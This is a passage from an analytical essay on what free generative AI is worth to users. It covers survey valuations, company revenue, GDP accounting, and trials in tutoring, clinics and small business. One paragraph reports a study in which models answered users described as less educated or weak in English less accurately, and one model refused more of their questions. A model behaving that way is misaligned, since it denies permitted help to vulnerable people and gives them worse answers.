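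### One offer per person

For the AI study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed American adults who had used AI at least once. After removing unreliable responses, they had 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools "like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one randomly chosen amount: $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500.

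One person's answer gives little information, since someone who refuses $20 might accept $21 or hold out for $2,000. But the offers were random, so the people offered $20 should be similar to those offered $200. Plotting the share who refuse at each price therefore gives a demand curve.

The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the answers. In their model, the probability that a user accepts an offer of *p* dollars is

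Λ(α + β ln *p*)

where Λ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the data. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the price, doubling an offer from $10 to $20 has the same effect inside the brackets as doubling it from $100 to $200.

The median value is the price at which the curve gives a probability of one half, which is exp(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve of refusals between $0 and $500. Each dollar counts only for users who value AI at that amount or more, so the hundredth dollar counts only for users who value it at $100 or more. Adding up the share of users counted at each dollar gives the average value per user, with values above $500 counted as $500.

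In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 a month and the median $11.48. To get a national total, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a separate survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, in which 56% of American adults used generative AI. They applied that rate to the population aged 18 to 64, which gave 115.33 million users:

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 months = $172.3 billion a year

That is roughly half a percent of American GDP. The last row of the table shows what the total would be if every user valued AI at the median.

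| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Yearly total, using the mean | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |
| Yearly total, using the median | $4.0 billion | $15.9 billion |

The paper's text also gives the 2025 median as $2.27, but its table of results has $3.39. In a smaller survey in December 2024, the median was only 52 cents, so the typical user seems to value AI more than before, but still only a little.

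Of the $56 billion increase between the two surveys, about $31 billion came from existing users valuing AI more, and $19 billion came from new users, counted at the value in the first survey. The other $5 billion or so came from the combined effect of having more users and a higher value per user.

Nguyen, who co-wrote the paper, keeps the estimate up to date on a page with the same title, *What is generative AI worth?* Nguyen put the total at $183 billion in July 2026, up 58% in a year. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so all the growth in those months came from new users. The fall may be noise, or people who take up AI late may have less use for it.

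### How much depends on a few dozen answers

The mean is almost eleven times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. Of the people offered $500, 12% refused. The calculation counts them at exactly $500, so they contribute 0.12 × $500 = $60, about half of the mean. Only about one respondent in seven saw that offer, so the 12% is roughly 33 people.

The estimate may depend even more on the top of the range, because the researchers calculated the mean from the fitted curve rather than the raw answers. A curve of this form with a median of $11.48 and a mean of $124.50 implies that about 17% of users would refuse $500, more than actually did. Those users would contribute about $87 of the $124.50 mean.

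Some of the people who refused presumably meant it. A freelance programmer could easily lose more than $500 by going a month without AI. Others may have disliked the idea of the deal, or not thought hard about an offer they knew wasn't real. The national total would be about $255 billion if all of the 12% would have held out for $1,000, and about $91 billion if they actually valued AI at the median.

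Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical answers can be biased. They argue that the bias is probably similar in each survey, which would make the trend more reliable than the level. That is reasonable, although the trend could also change if a handful of people answered the $500 offer differently.

At the bottom of the same curve, about 27% of users would give up AI for a month for $1. Among all working-age Americans, 44% don't use it. Together, these two groups make up about 59% of working-age Americans, so the direct benefit to the typical person is close to zero. People in both groups may still gain from others' use of AI, which the survey wasn't designed to measure.

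In an earlier study, *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) offered 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to stop using the site for a month, and told them that some would actually be paid. Facebook's owner, Meta, employed several of the researchers and could check whether people stayed away. Even with real money, 24% refused $100, while half of users would have stopped for $31.

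In that study, the researchers calculated national totals from the median and found that Facebook was worth $137 billion a year to Americans. The same method gives $15.9 billion for AI in March 2026. The studies used different samples several years apart, so this doesn't prove that Facebook is worth nine times as much as AI. But the headline figure of $172 billion for AI is not comparable with the older figures for other free products, and looks much larger beside them than it should.

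### Who values AI most

How often people use AI predicts its value to them better than anything else in the survey. The median value for regular users was $36.90 a month higher than for infrequent users, after adjusting for other differences. It was $9.40 higher for men than for women, and $9.10 higher for people who use AI at work than for those who don't. Which chatbot people used made no significant difference.

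Older users valued AI more than younger users did, although older people are much less likely to use it. Perhaps older people with little need for a chatbot never started using one, while younger people with little need use one anyway.

The gender difference qualifies OpenAI's evidence that ChatGPT has reached the general population. About as many women as men use ChatGPT, but women in this survey were 11 percentage points more likely than men of similar age, income and background to accept the offer they got. The gap shrinks to about 7 points after adjusting for how, and how much, they used AI.

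Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe income as only weakly related to value. People with higher incomes were a little less likely to accept an offer, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for how often people used AI. People living outside cities placed a lower value on AI, but that difference also lost significance after the adjustment.

The unadjusted comparison better shows who benefits, because if richer people get more from AI by using it more, that is still a larger benefit. Even in that comparison the gap was modest, so this survey gives little support to the idea that free AI is mainly valuable to the rich, at least among Americans who already use it. Value varies far more between heavy and light users than between income groups.

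### Comparing users' gains with company revenue

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that consumers capture most of the gains from AI chatbots. They compare the $172.3 billion of surplus with $14.2 billion, which they describe as the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2025. On those figures, users get 92% of the total. They consider this consistent with the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept only about 3% of the gains from major technological advances in the late 20th century.

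The $14.2 billion is a forecast of worldwide spending on generative AI models by all customers, so it does not measure consumer revenue. It comes from a press release by the research firm Gartner (2025) that mostly discussed organisations. A year later, Gartner (2026) put that spending at about $13 billion in 2025 and expected it to reach $28 billion in 2026.

The companies' revenue is much larger. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the rate at $105 billion in August, with a little over $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. It also cites an estimate of $175 billion for the whole generative AI market in June. The two companies' figures aren't quite comparable, because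 Anthropic counts the full price of tokens that customers buy through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share of those sales.

Comparing the $183 billion of surplus with $105 billion of revenue reduces the users' share to about 64%, and comparing it with $175 billion reduces it to 51%. These comparisons are also flawed, because the surplus is American and the revenue is worldwide. Much of the revenue also comes from businesses, whose gains the survey left out. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and saves $3 million, the other $2 million goes to its partners, staff or clients, and the survey doesn't count it.

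A fairer test would leave out business revenue. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that consumers provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 and provide about 20% of Anthropic's. Applying those shares to the August figures gives roughly $37 billion a year in consumer revenue worldwide. American users' surplus alone would be about five times that amount, or less than half of it if the surplus is closer to $15.9 billion.

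Comparing American surplus with American revenue is better still. Egan and colleagues found that 2.9% of American consumers were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. If that share holds for all of the roughly 270 million American adults, and each subscriber pays $20 a month, they spend about $1.9 billion a year. Card records probably miss some subscriptions, such as those bought through a phone's app store, but even five times that amount would be below the lowest estimate of surplus.

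So whichever estimate is right, American consumers probably get most of the value of the chatbots they use at home. This doesn't show that the public gets most of the gains from AI as a whole, because businesses pay for so much of it. Revenue is also a poor measure of what owners gain. AI companies' profits are much smaller than their revenue because they spend huge sums on computing, but the increase in the value of their shares may be far larger than their revenue.

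### Why so few people pay

Egan and colleagues studied 114 billion card transactions by 174 million American consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. They looked for payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Nearly everyone who paid was on a plan costing $30 a month or less. People earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as people earning less than $50,000.

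The gap between rich and poor is smaller than one might expect for a product that costs $240 a year, but larger than the gap the Stanford researchers found in how much users value AI. This suggests that free access spreads the benefit more evenly than paid access would.

Few people pay $20 a month for AI, even though the average user would supposedly want $124.50 to go without it, because the two amounts measure different things. A subscriber pays for the difference between the free version and the paid one, while the survey asked people to give up both. People also tend to demand more for giving up something they have than they would pay to get it. Economists have documented this gap for many goods, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that willingness to accept is the right measure for something people already own.

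Judging by the card data, the survey respondents also appear to have been unusually keen on AI. About a quarter of those surveyed in March 2026 had a paid subscription, including any their employers paid for. If 2.9% of consumers pay and a little over half use AI, only about 5% of users pay for it themselves. Employers' subscriptions and gaps in the card data could explain part of this difference, but probably not all. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and 56% had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the national share.

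Egan and colleagues found that only 20% to 45% of subscribers, depending on the company, were still paying the same company a year later, a lower share than for many other subscriptions. Switching increased around the release of major new models.

CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* gives a more positive account, based on data from the bank PNC. It describes subscriptions as "getting stickier", with an average length of seven months. The two accounts differ less than they seem to. If a seventh of subscribers cancelled every month, the average subscription would last seven months, but only about 16% of subscribers would remain after a year. Many subscriptions in the PNC data are probably still running, so they will end up lasting longer than the data shows.

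### What competition does for users

Egan and colleagues used the card data to model how consumers choose between AI services. They found that people who like one company's product tend to like the others too, and prefer a particular company much less strongly than they prefer AI in general. People are also very sensitive to price, so if OpenAI charged much more for the same quality, many of its customers would leave for Google or Anthropic.

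The researchers predict that competition will hold prices down and let consumers keep a large share of the surplus. In this account, users benefit because companies can't stop them from leaving, and the companies' good intentions hardly matter. This supports the claim that AI benefits the public but weakens the claim that any one company's mission is the reason.

The prediction depends on the companies' models staying about equally good. If one company pulled well ahead, it could charge more. The data also end in April 2026, before OpenAI launched dots, its personal agents. An agent that can access a household's accounts and has learned the household's habits could be much harder to replace than a chatbot, and people who depend on one may accept higher prices.

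Competition could also make free accounts harder to fund. If companies can't earn much from subscribers, they have less money to spend on people who pay nothing, and advertising is unlikely to replace that revenue in poor countries. Egan and colleagues studied only paying customers, so their results don't show how competition will affect people who don't pay.

### Counting free AI as barter

Another way to value free AI is by what it costs to provide. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026) uses this method. It is a working paper for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates American GDP, but not an official estimate.

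When a newspaper or website carries advertisements, official statistics record only the advertiser's payment. Nakamura and colleagues also count a trade between the company and its audience, who receive free content in exchange for looking at advertisements or handing over personal data. Statisticians already do something similar when they count the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves.

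Nakamura and colleagues treat free chatbots as marketing for the paid versions and assume that the free service is worth what it costs to produce. If a company spends $100 million running a free chatbot, and people use it half for work and half at home, the $50 million of home use adds to GDP. The work half doesn't add to it directly, because businesses use it to produce other things they sell.

On this approach, counting free content raises real GDP growth by 0.09 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2022, and by 0.22 points between 2022 and 2025. These figures cover all free content, including television and websites. The researchers think AI probably explains the larger increase after 2022.

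Most of the effect comes from prices. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that the price of AI content fell by 41% a year between 2022 and 2025, so the same spending bought far more of it each year. No market sets this price, so they constructed it by averaging the price of cloud computing with an index based on how quickly AI training datasets have grown. If twice as much training data doesn't make AI twice as useful, they have overestimated the growth.

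A cost-based estimate can't show whether free AI benefits people. A free chatbot that cost $1 billion to make would count as $1 billion of content even if nobody liked it, while one that saved lives would count for very little if it cost little to make. Nakamura and colleagues state clearly that their study does not measure welfare. Their method helps keep GDP consistent because it treats a free product like any other output, but it can't replace the surveys.

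### What a dollar means in a poorer country

The AI surveys cover only the United States, where perhaps one in ten of ChatGPT's users live. Extending them to poorer countries would be difficult even with good samples, because people's answers depend on how badly they need money.

Suppose a farm worker in Malawi earns $50 a month and would give up her chatbot for $10, while an American accountant earns $6,000 a month and would want $100 to give up his. In dollars, AI is worth ten times as much to the accountant, but the farm worker is asking for a fifth of her monthly income and the accountant for less than 2% of his. A total in dollars would therefore make it look as though AI mainly benefits Americans, even though it might matter more to the farm worker's life.

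The Facebook study found this pattern between countries. The median value of a month of Facebook ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway, about five times as much. Norway's income per person was six or seven times Romania's, so Facebook was worth slightly more to Romanians relative to their income. Across ten digital products, including Google Search, WhatsApp and YouTube, the researchers found that lower-income people and countries gained more relative to their income. They concluded that free digital products may reduce inequality.

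This is the best evidence that a free product can benefit poorer people more, but it doesn't cover the poorest. ITIF's *Digital Goods Have Increased Total Consumer Welfare Across 13 Nations by Trillions* (2023) lists the countries surveyed, and none is low-income. The survey also included only people who already used Facebook.

If Indian users valued AI at the same share of national income per person as Americans do, the mean value would be about $4 a month and the median about 37 cents. A benefit that mattered equally to people in both countries would therefore look tiny in India when measured in dollars. These figures are not estimates of how much Indians value AI, because they may have fewer alternatives to a chatbot, such as a family doctor or a paid tutor, and may therefore value it more.

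### Using AI because everyone else does

The survey asked each person about giving up AI while everyone else kept it. For some uses, this makes AI look more valuable than it is to people as a group. For example, a job seeker who gave up chatbots could fall behind rivals who kept using them, but would not have that disadvantage if everyone gave them up.

In a class of 30 students where the teacher awards a fixed number of top grades, each student might demand $50 to go without a chatbot for a month, because the other 29 would get ahead. Adding up their answers gives a surplus of $1,500. But if the whole class gave up chatbots together, nobody would fall behind, and the students might accept far less. They might even prefer a class without chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that they left out such side effects, citing addiction and the loss of expertise as examples.

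The problem is probably smaller for AI than for social media, whose value depends largely on other people using it. In the March 2026 survey, 83% of respondents used AI to look up information, and a recipe or an explanation of a medical term is worth the same to someone whether or not the neighbours have a chatbot. But nearly half used AI for their jobs, where falling behind colleagues can hurt them, and those people valued it more. Researchers could find out how much this matters by asking people what they would want in return for giving up AI for a month if their classmates or colleagues had to give it up too.

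## Whether using AI leaves people better off

Randomised trials are a better test of premise 3, that using AI leaves people better off, because they measure people's profits, health or exam results. Surveys of what users think a chatbot is worth can't settle the premise, because users can be wrong about what it does for them. By late 2026 there were many such trials, several in Africa. Most tutoring programmes raised test scores, but an AI adviser made no clear difference to the average small business, and AI in clinics improved written records more than patients' health. Few of the trials tested a free account on its own.

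### A business adviser in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 Kenyan business owners. They gave a randomly chosen group a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. They found no clear average effect on revenue or profit.

The average combined two different effects. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, reports that the adviser made owners who had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If those effects applied to profits, a stall earning $50 a month would lose about $5 and a shop earning $300 would gain about $45.

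Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which suggestions they acted on. An owner who asks how to get more customers might be told to cut prices, advertise or stock new products, and she needs some business sense to know which of these would harm her business.

GPT-4 is far behind the models that free users had by late 2026. A better model would presumably make fewer bad suggestions, leaving less for the owner to judge. But the trial gives reason to doubt that equal access helps the worst off most, because the worst off in it probably lost money.

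### Tutoring in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

Tutoring trials have had better average results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), tested an after-school English programme at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Students aged about 15 could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, working in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. A teacher supplied the opening prompt and walked around to keep them on task. A lottery among volunteers decided who took part, and those not chosen had only their normal lessons.

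Education researchers usually report gains in standard deviations (SD), which measure a gain against the spread of scores. A gain of 0.3 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. The Nigerian students scored 0.31 SD higher on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.24 SD higher on the English part. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on their regular English exam, which covered the whole year's work. The median education trial in poorer countries raises scores by 0.10 SD.

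De Simone and colleagues equate their result to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. Students in such schools typically learn very little in a year, so this is less surprising than it sounds. The researchers also predict a gain of up to 2.2 SD from a full school year of sessions, by multiplying the gain per session (0.031 SD) by 72 sessions. That would put an average student above 98% of the original group. The prediction assumes that the seventieth session would teach as much as the tenth, which seems very optimistic.

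The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the extra teaching time. Lottery winners got up to 18 hours of supervised English practice and losers got none, so the same hours with a workbook might have raised scores too. In addition, 36% of the winners and 50% of the losers missed the final test. The researchers checked how much this could have distorted the result and still found a gain.

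Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested AI without adding lesson time. The trial covered 1,763 students at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classes spent half of their usual maths lessons working in pairs with Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly responds with questions instead of answers. Teachers in both groups had the same training. Scores rose by 0.26 SD, although the plausible range is 0.03 to 0.49. Google has an interest in a good result, but it hired an outside firm to write and run the tests.

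In both Sierra Leone and Nigeria, students who were already ahead gained more. In Sierra Leone, students who started one standard deviation (SD) above average gained an estimated 0.45 SD or so, compared with about 0.06 SD for those who started one SD below. In Nigeria, students from better-off homes also gained more, perhaps because many poorer students had hardly used a computer before. Girls there gained more than boys, but a single low-scoring girls' school may account for that.

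Google & Fab AI suspect that weak reading, inexperience with computers and low motivation hold back the students who start behind. They write that their programme is "not a technological fix", and credit the teachers who planned the lessons as much as they credit Gemini.

### Clinics in Nairobi and Kano

The health trials gave AI to clinicians, not patients. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks what the clinician types during a visit and warns of possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits. OpenAI, a partner in the study, reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But reviewers identified those errors from the written records, without seeing the patients.

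In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave the tool to about half of 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics in 2025 and enrolled 9,691 of their patients for follow-up. Although treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians. Their data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, so they couldn't show that it prevented any. They found no sign that the effect depended on a patient's age or sex.

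The tool did improve the records. Reviewers were more likely to approve of the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan when the clinician had used it. It cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so it may have saved money even if it didn't make anyone healthier.

Better plans might not have led to better health for a few reasons. Most patients recover anyway, and Penda already had a strong system for checking quality, which left little room to improve. Clinicians also did not follow a lot of good advice. For the study, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only a fifth of these cases.

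In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether good records mean good care. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers with three years' training examined patients and wrote a care plan, then revised it after getting feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined the same patient and later graded both plans without knowing which was which. For ethical reasons, treatment followed the doctor's plan.

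Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly said the feedback was helpful. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no clear gain. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient. Health workers followed about a third of them and were barely better than chance at choosing those that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

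As in Kenya, the difficulty was knowing which advice to take. People in the Kano trial were very satisfied with help that hardly improved their decisions, which is also a reason for caution about surveys in which users put a price on AI.

### Students with an ordinary chatbot

The best-known evidence that AI can do harm comes from Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided about 1,000 high school students into three groups for maths practice. One group had ordinary GPT-4, another had a version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and the third had no AI.

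With ordinary GPT-4, students solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test that everyone took unaided. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the hint version solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored about the same on the test.

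That experiment lasted only four sessions. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths programme. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to work through on the screen. In the three years or so after ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no clear change in fifth grade. On placement tests, students sped up on word problems only when they were unsupervised.

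College students also remembered less. In supervised tests, their odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25% relative to graph problems. FutureEd puts the share of correct answers after the fall at about 60%, which implies that it was about 67% before. The 25% estimate is imprecise, and the data would fit a fall of anywhere from 2% to 44%.

Nobody assigned these students to use AI, and FutureEd points out that the study can't prove they used it. But a general decline in maths skills, such as one after the pandemic, should have affected graph problems too. Most of the researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS and has no obvious reason to want a finding that ALEKS students learn less.

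*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result with an ordinary chatbot. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. On a test without AI straight afterwards, those students scored 0.28 standard deviations (SD) higher than the others. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, although that difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. More of the AI group broke the rules during the first test, so some of the initial gain may have come from cheating.

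The gain was mostly in the middle of the score range, with little change among the strongest and weakest students. It also seems to have depended on how students used the chatbot. Those who asked it to explain things kept most of their advantage, while those who had it write for them handed in much better essays that day but had no advantage a week later. This comparison is weak evidence, because only about seven students had the chatbot write for them, and they had chosen to work that way.

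Nearly all students in this experiment used the full 35 minutes, so using AI couldn't save them much time, whereas ALEKS students could finish early. This difference may explain much of the disagreement, because a chatbot can help people learn more per minute but also lead them to study for less time. If it raised learning per minute by 10% and cut study time by 27%, students would learn about 20% less overall.

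Restricting AI use doesn't always help students. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor throughout, or a textbook with a tutor they could use only after reading on their own. Students with unrestricted access did 0.21 SD better than those who had to read first. Across 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, AI raised learning by an average of 0.19 SD. Many of those experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average isn't a good estimate for a free chatbot, but it does mean the Turkish result isn't typical.

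### Tutors that students ignore

If students learn less when a chatbot gives them answers, a chatbot that withholds answers might avoid the problem. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested one for two years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly chosen students used the maths site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which the researchers had set to coach them without giving answers. These students' scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as the gain from practising on Khan Academy without AI.

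Almost every student tried the tutor, but few used it much. The median student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised. Students contacted the tutor in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. According to one press summary of Oreopoulos and Low's findings, students largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers.

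Free chatbots have the same problem. In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that free users can turn on or off. A student with homework due in an hour has a good reason to turn it off.

University teachers had more success with tools they made themselves. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 7,200 students. The researchers invited instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, most of them in subjects like statistics and data analysis. The instructors built practice tutors, coaches that answered questions with questions, and role-plays with simulated clients. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would start using the tools at once and which would wait a term. Scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 SD when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 SD when they compared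 individual students.

Students in the classes that waited could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home, so the trial comes close to measuring what a specially made tool adds for people who already have a free one. The tool added quite a lot, although the plausible range for the smaller figure runs from 0.02 to 0.51 SD. Li and colleagues also left out some classes because students could have used AI in the exam, which was a good reason, but they hadn't planned to do so in advance.

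Exam results improved, but course evaluations didn't. Even here, one instructor reported that some students used the tool a lot while the rest used it once.

### Answers in Hausa and answers to less educated users

Two people with the same free account may not get equally good answers if they use different languages. Companies train models mostly on English text, and models have tended to do worse in languages with less written material. OpenAI tested this in 2024 with school science questions that it had translated into several African languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 54 percentage points lower in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak, than in English. For GPT-4o, the gap was under 20 points. It has probably narrowed further since then, at least for multiple-choice questions, but a model can pick the right option in Hausa and still write the language awkwardly.

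The quality of a model's answers may also depend on who the user appears to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara asked three models the same factual questions, adding a short description of an imaginary user. The models were less accurate when the user was described as having little education or weak English, and the drop was largest for users with both. One of the models, Claude 3 Opus, refused about 11% of questions from such users, compared with about 4% without a description.

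All three models are long out of date, and newer ones make fewer mistakes of every kind. The test was also artificial, because few people start a chat by describing their schooling. But spelling and grammar reveal some of the same information, and chatbots increasingly remember what users have told them. Companies could check whether the problem persists by asking the same questions in fluent and broken English and publishing the results.

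### Heavy use and loneliness

Some people use ChatGPT for company or emotional support. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, reports a four-week experiment with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

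People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the result doesn't show that heavy use harms people. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one left people better or worse off.

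Researchers could pay some heavy chatbot users to stop for a month, as in the Facebook study, and then compare how they feel with how heavy users who weren't paid to stop feel. This would also show whether the price people put on keeping AI matches how much it benefits them.

### What the programmes added to the chatbot

The table compares the main learning trials. In the Ghana trial (De Simone and colleagues), students borrowed a phone for an hour a week to study with a maths tutor on a messaging app.

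| Place | Tool | Setting | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Free Copilot with prepared prompts | After school, with teachers | +0.31 SD |
| Sierra Leone | Gemini, mostly asking questions | Maths lessons, with teachers | +0.26 SD |
| Ghana | Maths tutor | Studying independently, one hour a week | +0.36 SD |
| Turkey | Ordinary GPT-4 | Maths classes | 17% lower scores |
| Turkey | GPT-4 with hints | Maths classes | No difference |
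| American college | Ordinary ChatGPT | Supervised, up to 35 minutes | +0.21 SD after a week |
| Tennessee | Khanmigo | Daily maths sessions | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
| 19 universities | Tools built by instructors | University courses | +0.26 to 0.32 SD |

No single factor explains the results. The Turkish students used GPT-4 in class and still learned less, while the students in Ghana studied on their own and learned more. An ordinary chatbot harmed students in one trial and helped them in another. In the successful programmes, someone had set aside time for learning, and most students seem to have spent it thinking about the subject. Students in Tennessee also had time set aside, but they mostly didn't use the tutor.

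Contractor and Reyes found further support for this in six experiments that tried to change how people use the same AI tool, for instance by making it withhold answers or giving students written advice. Four of the six raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

Students in the Nigerian trial used a free chatbot, but the programme also gave them a room, a timetable, a teacher and a shared computer, none of which comes with a free account. De Simone and colleagues report a gain worth 3.2 years of schooling for every $100, which implies that the programme cost roughly $50 to $60 per student. A company that cites the trial as evidence for its free tier would be taking credit for what that money bought. The free chatbot still helped, because the programme would have cost more if the schools had needed to pay for software.

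It would also be unfair to judge free chatbots mainly by whether students learn from them. A student who has AI write her essay misses the learning the essay was meant to provide, but a tenant who has AI write to his landlord wants a good letter, and it doesn't matter much if he couldn't write another one unaided. Much everyday use is closer to the tenant's, and the trials provide little evidence about it, so the harm in Turkey and the gains in Sierra Leone don't show whether free AI harms or helps its users in general.

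The evidence on who gains most is mixed but worrying. Stronger participants gained more in Kenya, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, where the question of who benefits matters most. Contractor and Reyes cite one contrary experiment, in which adults with less education kept some of their gains on a later task without AI. In another experiment, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Judgment, literacy and experience with computers are conversion factors, and giving everyone the same account doesn't equalise them.

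Researchers could test premise 3 directly in a place where few people use AI. They would give a random half of households a phone, enough mobile data and a free account, with no training, and compare the two halves' incomes, health and children's schooling a year later. If the poorest households had gained as much as the others, that would be much better evidence for free access than any trial that provided a teacher.

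## Who gains and loses income

Someone who benefits from using a free chatbot can still lose income because of AI. Premise 4 of the argument from free access is that AI doesn't cause people other losses that cancel the benefit. By late 2026, economists had found no general fall in pay or employment caused by AI, but their studies couldn't have detected a loss as small as the typical user's gain.

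### How AI moves money

Suppose an accounting firm pays ten bookkeepers $50,000 each and sells $700,000 of services a year, which leaves $200,000 for its owners. After it buys AI for $20,000, eight bookkeepers can do all the work, so it lays off the other two and saves $100,000 in wages.

The AI company gets $20,000 of that and passes much of it on to chip makers and data centre owners. When chips are scarce, chip makers can charge far more than the chips cost to produce, and economists call the excess a rent. Who gets the other $80,000 depends on competition. If rival firms have the same AI, all the firms will have to cut their fees, and clients will get most of the money. Otherwise the firm's owners can keep it, unless the eight remaining bookkeepers negotiate a raise.

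The owners may also gain immediately from future savings. If investors expect the extra $80,000 to recur every year, they might pay $1 million more for the firm.

The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers; the rest goes to owners of capital. In the accounting firm, the equivalent figure is wages as a share of output, which is 71% before the firm buys AI. Afterwards, wages are 59% of what remains once the firm has paid for the AI, or 67% if it passes the whole $80,000 on to clients. The labour share falls in both cases, but in the second the public gets cheaper accounts and the owners gain nothing. A falling labour share is therefore a sign that workers may be losing out, but it doesn't prove that they are poorer.

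The two people who lost their jobs may well use a free chatbot, and it may be good at helping them look for work.

### The pay cut that cancels the benefit

Half of American AI users would give up chatbots for a month for about $11.48, according to their answers in the March 2026 survey. That is about $138 a year, which a 0.28% pay cut would cancel for someone who earns $50,000. The mean value is $124.50 a month, or $1,494 a year, which a pay cut of about 3% would cancel on the same salary.

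These figures only illustrate the comparison. Nobody has shown that AI has cut the typical worker's pay by 0.28%, or by any other amount, and if AI instead raised pay by 0.28%, the typical user's gain would double. The figures also ignore tax. Accounting for it would make the break-even pay cut somewhat larger, because part of each lost dollar of salary would have gone to the government.

Losing a job is much worse than a small pay cut. A person earning $50,000 a year loses about $4,200 in one month without work, before any unemployment benefit, which is roughly what the median user gains in 30 years. Even if AI put very few people out of work, premise 4 would be false for most of those who lost their jobs.

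### Pay records in Denmark

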